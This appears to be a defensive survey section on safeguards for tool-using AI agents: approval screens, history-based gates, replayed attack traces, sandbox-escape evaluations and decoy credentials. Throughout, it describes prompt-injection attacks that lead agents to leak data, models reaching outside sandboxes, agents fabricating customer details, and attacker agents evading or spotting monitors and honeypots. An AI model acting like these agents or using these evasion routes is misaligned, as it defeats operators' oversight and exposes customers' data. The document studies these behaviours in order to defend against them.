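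Everyday approval requests also tend to be the least informative. Products show detailed comparisons when an agent edits a file, but a typical request contains one line of raw command text, which is little help to a non-technical user such as an accounts clerk.

**Plan-level approval.** An agent can also ask less often if the person approves its plan before it starts. ACE, a research design in the survey, replaces step-by-step requests with one decision about an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and then of the finished code.

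The inbox agent's plan might be to find the disputed payment, refund any duplicate and reply to the customer. If the clerk approved the whole plan at once, they would make one decision instead of two or three and see what the steps were for. But they would approve a refund before anyone knew the amount. CaMeL's planner has a similar difficulty because it also has to commit to steps before the agent has read the email. The firm could approve the plan within bounds, such as one refund of up to £100 to the card that made the payment, and require a new request for anything else.

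### When a permitted action completes a forbidden task

A person can miss the danger in even a precise approval request if it covers only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. It is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw data that the user told the agent not to send.

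A sequence gate might block the email, but if a person is to decide, the screen has to show how the file came about. A full log contains that information and leaves the reviewer to piece it together. The paper proposes an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four principles:

- It repeats the user's restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action from a trusted record, ignoring the agent's own description.
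- It states the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones.
- It links each claim to the events that support it, and shows any gaps in the evidence.

In the invoice example, the screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to check whether sending it would break the restriction.

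Behind the screen, a monitor records each call and tracks where every file came from. If the agent makes a new file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file's recorded origins, *L*(*z′*), include the origins of all the inputs:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

This form of taint is cautious because it counts an input even if the agent copied nothing from it. The monitor then compares the action's likely effect with the user's policy and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

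Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers. Each saw one of four layouts and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
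| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two rows compare the old and new layouts with the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the new layout reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either layout. A real approver would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might stop looking for them.

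In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Without blocking, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, those figures fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The evidence for automatic blocking is much stronger, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

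When part of the record was missing, the automatic block stopped so many uncertain actions that the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what the monitor could not establish. The reviewer would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would need human judgement.

### A poor screen and a good one

Suppose staff have told the inbox agent that customers may see only their own records. A complaint from a customer called Dana Reid contains a hidden instruction, and the agent gathers other people's payment records into a file. It then proposes to email the file to Reid. The firm's allowlist permits this because Reid is a genuine customer. A poor approval screen might read:

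> The agent wants to send an email with one attachment.
>
> Allow · Always allow · Refuse

A better screen would give the clerk something to judge:

| Part of the screen | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Answer billing complaints. Customers may see only their own records." |
| Proposed action | Email statement.csv to Dana Reid, customer 4417 |
| Combined effect | The file contains payment records for 212 customers. This email would send all of them to Dana Reid. |
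| Evidence | 10:02, read Reid's email. 10:03, looked up 212 customers. 10:04, created statement.csv from the results. |
| Not known | Why the agent looked up the other 211 customers |
| Choices | Refuse · Edit · Allow this email once, within 15 minutes |

With the poor screen, the clerk would have to open the attachment to discover the problem, and "always allow" could let later attachments through unseen. The better screen shows the instruction and the effect together, so the clerk can easily see the conflict, but the clerk still has to trust the monitor. If the agent had collected the records through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover, the summary might be reassuring but wrong, so the clerk needs to be able to open the file and the log.

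The effect-based layout is better than a short description, but it takes longer to read. At the median times in the study, 50 requests a day would take about 28 minutes with the effect-based layout and 14 with the short description. The firm can spare that time for deletions and unusual attachments, but probably not for every reply the agent writes.

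## Do sequence gates catch harm at a tolerable cost?

A sequence gate takes up staff time only when it blocks something it should have allowed. Supporters say the history of a run reveals harm that can't be seen in any single call. Sceptics reply that legitimate work produces the same sequences, so a firm must either let the gate block useful work or loosen its rules until it misses real attacks.

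The supporters' clearest evidence comes from *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026), which contains 100 pairs of office workflows. Both versions in a pair end with the same action, but an earlier difference, such as a missing approval, makes one of them a violation. A model that saw only the final action and the policy caught 9% of the violations. When the same model first worked out the state of the workflow, it caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless versions.

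The size of that gap is partly by design, because the set contains only violations that no single action reveals. Access to history isn't enough on its own, since a rule that checked the earlier steps without interpreting them still let through 92% of the violations.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, found something similar with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction in untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the calls would have a 50% chance of identifying the unauthorised one. With the context, a small model scored 56% and a larger one 97%.

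Sceptics can cite *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a model trained to judge agents' tool calls. In a review of the model's 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In October 2026, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested temporal rules on traces of agent runs that other researchers had recorded, not on live agents. An existing program, MonPoly, read each trace and reported where the agent broke a rule.

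The recordings came mainly from two benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, and hides prompt injections in some of the content they read. It records whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. The main analysis used runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attacker succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680 runs with an attack, and another 123 runs had no attack. STAC contains 483 harmful chains built from ordinary tool calls. It has no harmless runs, so it can reveal misses but not false alarms.

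The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a certain kind of risky action. On AgentDojo, the results were:

| Action that needs an earlier approval | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or cancelling something | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Turning off a protection | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | 27.9% | 10.6% |
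| Changing settings or operating a device | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% |

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 71.8% of chains. In AgentDojo's banking setting, where attacks and legitimate tasks both involve moving money, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In its travel setting, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

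In the original study, the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8% across the 22 models whose AgentDojo runs the researchers replayed. A later paper, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), cites the 29.3% figure.

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so every risky call broke the rule that an approval must come first. In practice, the five rules worked as a list of risky tools, and the researchers acknowledge that a keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. The 29.3% figure therefore reflects the burden of flagging whole types of action. It provides little evidence about the burden of judging a call by its history, and the 70.1% detection rate is equally weak evidence for doing so.

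Two narrower rules did depend on history. One flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in account data the agent had already read. The other did the same for email recipients and directory data:

| Setting and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, payment to an unfamiliar payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office, anything sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
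| Office, email to an unfamiliar recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The "any payment" rule raises more false alarms than the payee rule, so a fair comparison needs to make their false alarm rates equal. If the firm ignored 5 of every 11 "any payment" alarms at random, both rules would flag 24% of harmless runs, but the "any payment" rule would flag only about 43% of successful attacks, compared with 70% for the payee rule. Using history therefore helps here, although the sample has just 25 harmless banking runs. In a larger pool of 700 harmless runs by many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

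This comparison favors gates that use the agent's history, because the single-call rule is so crude. A payment system that stores the firm's past payees could check a new payee against them without reading the agent's trace.

Rules like these also need a reliable trace. When the researchers planted false data where the agent would read it, the simple payee rule treated the attacker as familiar in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. Accepting only answers to lookups the agent had actually made stopped every evasion they tested and added no false alarms.

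Even the payee rule raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking payments automatically. If 1 run in 100 contained a successful attack, about 3% of the rule's alarms would be correct. The researchers consider their general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking.

An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. The general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, usually one call ahead. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call, which would still leave time to block it.

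### Information missing from the recordings

The benchmarks record whether an attack succeeded but omit much of the information a history rule needs. None of the traces shows when each call happened, the system's state before and after it, or whether the call could be reversed. Without call times, a rule that approvals expire after an hour can't be tested on these benchmarks.

AgentDojo's tasks include no approvals because the user sends one message and the agent does the rest alone. STAC's users send more than one message, but they clearly give permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains.

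For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. τ-bench's policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a record. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. These runs would suit approval rules much better, but they contain no labelled attacks.

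The study recommends logging 12 facts about every event, including the time, the source of any data, an approval number and the state before and after. The inbox team could record most of these itself and then test a rule such as "no refund without an approval in the past hour" on its own runs.

### Three designs in The Verifier Tax

A recording cannot show whether an agent finishes its work after a gate blocks it. In March 2026, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this with live agents on the τ-bench tasks. They compared three designs:

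- In the basic design, one model chooses tool calls and they run immediately.
- In Triad, the model first plans, then proposes an action, then checks it in a separate step against general ideas of correctness.
- Triad-Safety works the same way, but the checking step also has the company's written rules.

Every role used the same model. If the checker rejected an action, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went ahead anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

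Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule on the way. Their two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are both small. The table shows the cases with the largest and one of the smallest gains in safe success:

| Model and tasks | Design | Safe success | Unsafe success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Basic | 0.7% | 28.0% | 71.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Triad | 5.3% | 20.7% | 74.0% |
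| GLM-4-9B, airline | Triad-Safety | 4.7% | 20.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | Basic | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | Triad | 0.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | Triad-Safety | 0.6% | 20.9% | 78.5% |

In the airline case, checking made some unsafe successes safe and turned others into failures. In the shop case, it changed almost nothing. The two checked designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

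The paper varied the number of turns allowed, not the length of the tasks, although it describes its results as depending on interaction length. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the basic agent had succeeded in 14.7% of runs by turn 10 and 28.7% by turn 30. Triad-Safety went from 14.0% to 25.3%, so it fell slightly further behind, but by less than the usual variation between runs. These figures don't separate safe from unsafe success. In another test on the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gained two percentage points when the limit rose from 15 turns to 30, and nothing from further increases up to 80. Safe success stayed near zero at every limit.

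Sah and colleagues conclude that their checkers recognise violations well but that agents recover badly after being blocked. However, in their data, runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejection or other error. This suggests that most of the blocked runs would have failed anyway.

The checker also seems to have missed the most common violation, which was using invented or unsupported customer and order numbers. Sah and colleagues report that it stopped 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in the shop, but their audit found such numbers in 93.7% of that model's shop runs. In one run, a customer declined to identify himself, so the agent made up a name and postcode, and the system accepted them.

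A sequence gate could catch this exactly, by requiring every customer or order number to come from the user or an earlier lookup. Sah and colleagues proposed such a gate but did not test it, so their results are stronger evidence against using a small model to check itself than against rules that check an agent's earlier actions.

### Small checks that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026) that blocking can help an agent finish its work. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its tools carry out any properly written request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message.

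The researchers added four checks written in ordinary code. Three compare the proposed call with the policy and the current database, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

The improvement came mostly from the 26 of 50 tasks on which a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

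To see which checks deserved the credit, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution:

| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the rules? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change keep the same number of passengers? | 9 | 9 |

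The cancellation check produced nearly all the benefit. It reads the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken, so a customer's lie about when they booked does not affect the result. The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time. The only rule based on the agent's earlier actions, which requires it to read before writing, was right 78% of the time, and success rose slightly when Reddy and colleagues removed it from a larger set of checks.

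The agent didn't always recover after being blocked. On one task it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. With the stronger GPT-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but results got worse on three tasks after a check intervened. In the shop, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, the checks had no benefit, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a coding error blocked corrected requests.

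These results don't directly contradict those of Sah and colleagues. Reddy and colleagues used exact rules instead of a model's judgement, and they scored only the final database. They would count an agent that skipped an identity check but left the right booking in the database as a success, while Sah and colleagues would count it as an unsafe success. Reddy and colleagues also tested the checks on the same tasks throughout, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

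For the inbox, a database often holds the relevant history. The payment system already records whether the firm has refunded a charge, so a check there can prevent a second refund without using the trace. The trace is still necessary for facts the database lacks, such as whether the agent has just read a stranger's email.

Database checks also depend on someone choosing the right facts to check. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when a record changes between the agent's decision and its action. A guard that blocked any action on a changed record stopped 80% of the actions that were still safe. A guard that rechecked the conditions for the action stopped none of them, and neither guard allowed an unsafe action in the planned cases. But the second guard let through all five dangers its conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval.

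In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran live agents with a gate that combines database checks and history rules. The gate let through no call that its written policy forbade, and task success fell modestly. On τ²-bench, average success across five models dropped from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate refused calls without explanation, and to 70.9% when it explained the refusal. Of 1,702 calls it stopped, 411 broke a rule about order, usually because the agent acted before identifying the customer or reading the record.

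On a separate set of attacks, the gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read data, and that simple limit probably explains much of both changes.

### What a gate can guarantee

In a paper also from July 2026, Ray works out which properties a gate can enforce, building on Schneider's result that a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A gate with reliable facts can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories it can track in its memory. Examples include a daily spending cap for each recipient and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws access. Such a gate can guarantee that the agent won't take a forbidden action, but not that it will complete its task.

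Other policies need judgement. Whether an email contains private information, for example, may depend on a model that makes mistakes. Suppose the firm will accept a miss rate of at most β, and the judge sees information *I*. Ray writes roc*ᵢ*(β) for the lowest false positive rate that any rule using *I* could achieve. If *J* contains everything in *I* and also the history of the run, then

roc*ⱼ*(β) ≤ roc*ᵢ*(β).

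Adding history never worsens the best possible trade-off, which supports sequence gates in principle. But it may not improve the trade-off either, as when a clerk's refund to a friend leaves the same trace as an honest one. A real gate may also fall well short of the best possible rule.

The firm can use known violations to set a judge's threshold so that its expected miss rate stays below a target. This works only if future violations resemble the known ones, and a gate can meet the target by blocking everything. In Ray's test of 23 judges on short task descriptions, all of them blocked everything at a 5% target because there were too few violations to set a finer threshold. At a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items.

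### Why replay can mislead

The trade-off above assumes that a block doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. To test this, Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks with attacks, once without a gate and once with each of two model-based gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
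| Heavier | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The heavier gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of the agent's calls. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the heavier gate reduced completed work from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the results pair by pair. With the heavier gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 only when it was on. With the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only when it was off, and 22 only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking a call sometimes led the agent into a different attack.

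Some of those differences may be due to chance. With the same settings, attacks on the agent without a gate succeeded 45 times on these tasks in the first experiment and 38 times in the repeat. A second run without a gate would show how many pairs differ by chance. The heavier gate's overall benefit is too large for chance to explain, but the 5 new attacks are weaker evidence.

Whatever those counts are, recordings made without a gate can't show how an agent will react to a block. Suppose two inbox agents behave identically when nothing stops them, and both try to issue a refund without looking up the payment. When a gate blocks the refund, one agent looks up the payment and then issues the refund correctly, while the other searches old emails for a different key. The firm can't tell which agent it has by analyzing recordings made without the gate, because they are the same for both.

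The wording of a refusal can affect whether a model retries a blocked action. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and asked four small models what to do next. When told only that the record had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy, the models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. When told which condition had failed and given the current value, they did so 1.6% of the time.

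Replay can therefore make a rule look better or worse than it is. It counts an attack as caught even though a live agent might reach the same result another way, and it counts a false alarm against the rule even though the agent might recover with one more call. Replay is still an easy way to compare rules on identical behaviour and discard those that flag too much ordinary work.

### A fair live comparison

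Settling the disagreement requires a live test that compares history-based and single-call rules at the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a gate can appear better at catching attacks just because it blocks more. Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Sankar and colleagues made this comparison.

For the inbox, one version of the agent would have the best available checks on single calls and the database. Another would have rules that also use the trace. Fixed rules have no sensitivity setting, so the researchers would add, remove or narrow rules on a separate set of runs until both versions blocked the same share of harmless runs, say 1%. Refusals would be equally informative in both versions. Two more groups would run without a gate, to measure how much results vary by chance.

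The tasks would need to give a customer or clerk real opportunities to approve actions, and include both attacks and honest requests that use the same tools. The main results would be the share of attacks that cause harm and the share of honest tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule. The test would need many more harmless runs than the 123 behind the 29.3% figure. With 3,000 harmless runs, an observed false positive rate of 1% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%.

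## Do agents touch decoys, and does the alarm come in time?

Supporters of decoys expect a straying agent to touch one almost every time. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that decoys work because they exploit what an attacker wants, so someone after a company's cloud systems can't resist a key to them. obormot argues similarly that a firm's own agents, however they go wrong, end up using resources that nobody directed them to use.

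Sceptics doubt that agents will touch decoys so reliably. An agent may take a direct route to its goal and never come across the decoy. It may also recognise the decoy and leave it alone, or do the harm before reaching it. Thinkst, which sells decoys, bases its confidence on more than a decade of catching intruders, most of them presumably human.

### Anthropic's honeytoken replay

Supporters' best figure comes from Anthropic's December 2026 test, which used recordings from an evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the evaluation gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside it that would help finish the task. This might be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, in Chinese). The instructions may stress urgency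 or include a request to search, but they never authorise leaving the sandbox.

Pogorelec describes how the researchers turned these recordings into a test of honeytokens:

1. They ran 1,753 sessions inside a secure outer virtual machine with no internet access.
2. They recorded an escape whenever an agent set off a tripwire outside the inner sandbox. This happened in 1,294 sessions.
3. They replayed the sessions to see whether a honeytoken appeared in the text going to the model. In 1,209 of the escapes, or 93%, an inference hook would have blocked a request.

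In 11 of those 1,209 cases, the model had already received the secret when the hook blocked the agent. This can happen when an agent reads protected data in one step and a honeytoken in the next, because the hook can stop the agent from continuing but can't take back what an earlier request delivered. Without those 11 cases, the share is still just under 93%, so for this kind of escape the alarm nearly always came early enough to protect the secret.

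The figure is harder to apply to escapes in general because the researchers used a tripwire to identify them. An agent that got out without touching one would not be among the 1,294. The recorded agents were also never blocked, so the replay cannot show whether they would have tried another route if they had been.

### What tempting sandboxes leave out

Agents escaped in 74% of the replayed sessions. O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside in only a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios, which are designed to tempt them. An office agent with a well-configured sandbox and an ordinary task should stray much less often. According to 杨, Anthropic warns against reading Siren's results as the probability of harm in real use.

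The replay also does not measure a false positive rate. That would have required many ordinary sessions in which the agent had no reason to leave its sandbox, with honeytokens placed where a firm would put them.

Even a correct alarm may reveal little about the agent's intentions. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. 杨 reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was 0.6% to 1.6%. On those figures, fewer than one in ten of the agents that reached outside misused what they found. A honeytoken that raises an alarm when read would stop them all. That is reasonable if the firm wants agents to stay inside the sandbox, but staff shouldn't treat each alarm as an attack.

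Clear instructions reduce alarms. When the researchers described the sandbox in the system prompt and told models to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. The inbox agent's instructions could also forbid it to use any credential it finds in an email. That would make it less likely to try the fake administrator's key, and any attempt would be more worrying.

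A sandbox also makes decoys easy to place because everything outside it is off limits. The accounts inbox has no such clear boundary between safe and harmful actions, so the 93% figure doesn't apply to it.

### Decoys and an allowlist in AgentShield

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested decoys against prompt injection, which is closer to the leak from the accounts inbox. Their system, published in May, checks each tool call before it runs. It combines:

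- three fake tools, including `export_all_user_data` and `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, which only return an error
- five fake credentials, such as an API key and an administrator's password, which raise an alarm if they appear in a call's arguments
- an allowlist of argument values, such as known accounts for bank transfers and approved domains for email.

Rassul and Rashid ran 128 attacks in each of the four office and consumer settings of the AgentDojo benchmark, for a total of 512 runs per model. The attacks were in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish.

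| Model | Attack runs that raised an alarm | Alarms from fake tools | Alarms from the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The alarm rates look low because the models ignored many of the attacks. Among attacks that Rassul and Rashid counted as successful, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 against GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 against GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini count is hard to reconcile with another test in the paper, in which no attack succeeded against that model in 512 runs without AgentShield. The two tests may define success differently, but the perfect score is weak evidence until someone explains the gap.

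The allowlist accounted for most detections on every model. If the firm set it to refuse unapproved values, it would stop those calls without any decoy. The fake credentials raised no alarms in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that held them, but they did catch some attacks designed to steal credentials. AgentShield is therefore better evidence for restricting where an agent can send money and data than for using decoys.

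The language of the attack made only a modest difference to the alarm rate. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate ranged from 32.8% for mixed-language attacks to 45.3% for English ones, while on the two open-weight models it stayed between 24% and 27%. A lower rate does not necessarily mean the traps worked less well, because there is nothing to detect when an agent ignores an attack.

None of the 485 harmless runs, all with GPT-4o-mini, set off a false alarm. Rassul and Rashid calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.79%. However, the runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, and repeating a task reveals little about other kinds of task. The same calculation for 97 runs allows a rate of up to 3.8%. Even at 0.79%, if 10 of an inbox's 10,000 runs were compromised, there would be about 79 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

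The fake tools' names help keep false alarms rare, because an honest agent has no obvious reason to call a tool whose name indicates that it sends data to an attacker. An attacker has little reason to request such a tool either, unless the test is built that way. One of the paper's sample attacks tells the agent to run `export_all_user_data`, which is a decoy. Alarms from such attacks show that the trap works when someone tells the agent to call the decoy.

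Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks simulating attackers with varying knowledge of the defences, and ran them in three languages with three repeats. Of the 84 attacks that succeeded across the four models, 77 raised an alarm. The other seven were all against the open-weight models and exploited gaps in what the allowlist covered. No attack succeeded undetected against the two commercial models, but GPT-5-mini obeyed none of the attacks in this test, so its results don't show whether the alarm would have caught a successful one.

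Some of these attacks warned the agent that a tool was a trap. The paper reports that agents called the fake tools 87 times despite the warning, and concludes that such warnings do not reliably work. But 87 is also the total number of fake-tool calls across all the adaptive tests, including attacks that told the agent to use a fake tool. Fewer than 87 calls must have followed a warning, unless every call came from the attacks that included one.

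GPT-5-mini made 52 of the 87 calls to decoys, but no attack on it succeeded. In those runs, the alarm would have warned staff before any harm was done.

### Decoys beside the path and on it

A decoy catches an agent only if the agent has a reason to go near it. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) tested this with small models attacking a mock records service. The service exposed a real access key by mistake, and Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on it, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Two sessions can't establish a rate, but they show that an agent with a working route can avoid every decoy.

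Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been. A second model attacked the service 20 times in each of three set-ups:

| Set-up | Agent exported the records | Agent lost access after using the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented every export, so adding the decoy could not prevent any more. The decoy identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions. In the other session, the agent read the decoy but tried an unrecognised credential, which failed. The comparison is valuable because most tests of decoys have no group that gets only the ordinary fix. But with only 20 sessions in each group, the true rate of successful exports after the fix could still be as high as 16%.

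The contact rate was also high because Ghifiardi told the agent where to look for the key and where to export the records, which made it almost certain to encounter the decoy. A hijacked inbox agent would get no such directions to an old mail folder.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) offers a formula for a less favourable case, in which real and fake credentials are both within reach. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the agent picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is

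*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the alarm fails even though the agent uses a decoy. Suppose the alarm never fails. One fake key beside one real key gives a 50% chance of catching the agent, and nine fake keys give 90%. Removing the real key gives 100%, provided that the agent tries a key at all. An agent that tries keys in random order until one works faces the same odds of reaching a decoy before a single real key. A real agent won't choose at random, however. It will probably start with the key whose label best fits its task, so a plausible label may matter more than the number of decoys.

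### Revoking access automatically

In a separate test on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi gave a simulated attacker a valid access token and had it log in to a decoy. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, the service had revoked the attacker's access and refused its next attempt to export records. That speed compares well with the thief who tried stolen cloud keys within ten seconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

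The well-behaved client in that test was a script. In another test, Ghifiardi included a legitimate LLM agent that had the correct key in its prompt. It visited the page with the decoy, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In a later session with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy but left it alone. Both models were small, and stronger ones may follow instructions more reliably, but an overeager inbox agent would make the first agent's mistake.

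Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and choosing narrow, reversible responses. In these tests, revocation lasted 15 minutes and affected only the agent that had used the key. For the inbox, an alert could suspend only the run that triggered it until someone had read the trace.

### Harm before the alarm

Fast revocation does nothing about what the agent did before it touched the decoy. Suppose a hijacked inbox agent goes through 1,000 customer records in random order and emails each one out as soon as it reads it. With *d* fake customers in the database, it sends an average of 1,000 / (*d* + 1) real records before it reaches a fake one. If the attacker asks for just 20 customers chosen at random, the agent may never reach one at all:

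| Fake customers among 1,000 real ones | Real records sent before the alarm, on average | Chance that a random batch of 20 includes a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2% |
| 9 | 100 | 17% |
| 49 | 20 | 62% |

If the agent collects all the records before it sends anything, one fake customer record is enough to stop the leak in time. The firm could partly force this order by capping how many emails the agent can send in a run.

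Defenders face a similar gap with outside attackers. In November 2026, Roh, Ryu and colleagues used decoys to divert attacking agents (*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*). Before an attack, a model reads a web application's code and plans fake pages and credentials for it. If a visitor touches one of these decoys, or attacks a part of the application that the model expected to be vulnerable, software treats the visitor as an attacker and sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

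Claude Opus 4.8 attacked 40 applications with known critical flaws and compromised 26 without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised 20 of the same 40 without the defence and none in the 31 valid runs with it. On 20 new applications, ARTEX compromised 15 without the defence and none with it. In about half of its runs against the defence, ARTEX's attack worked, but only on the copy.

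Diversion therefore moved working attacks away from the real application without stopping them. The remaining danger is the requests that reach the real application before the software identifies the attacker. Roh and colleagues' defence also relies on recognising each visitor, so an attacker who changed identity would be treated as new. A firm has little need to divert its own agent, because it can stop the run.

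### Recognising a decoy and bothering to check

Attackers' agents can learn to spot traps. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated attacker that identified common honeypots in 19% of cases with its usual prompt and in 97% when the prompt included clues about what to look for.

Agents that recognise a decoy don't always avoid it. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) summarises an experiment in which models playing attackers took the bait about 78% of the time, compared with about 37% for people. The models often went ahead after identifying the trap. Roh and colleagues saw something related in five of ARTEX's reports, which labelled one item as a decoy but presented another planted secret as genuine.

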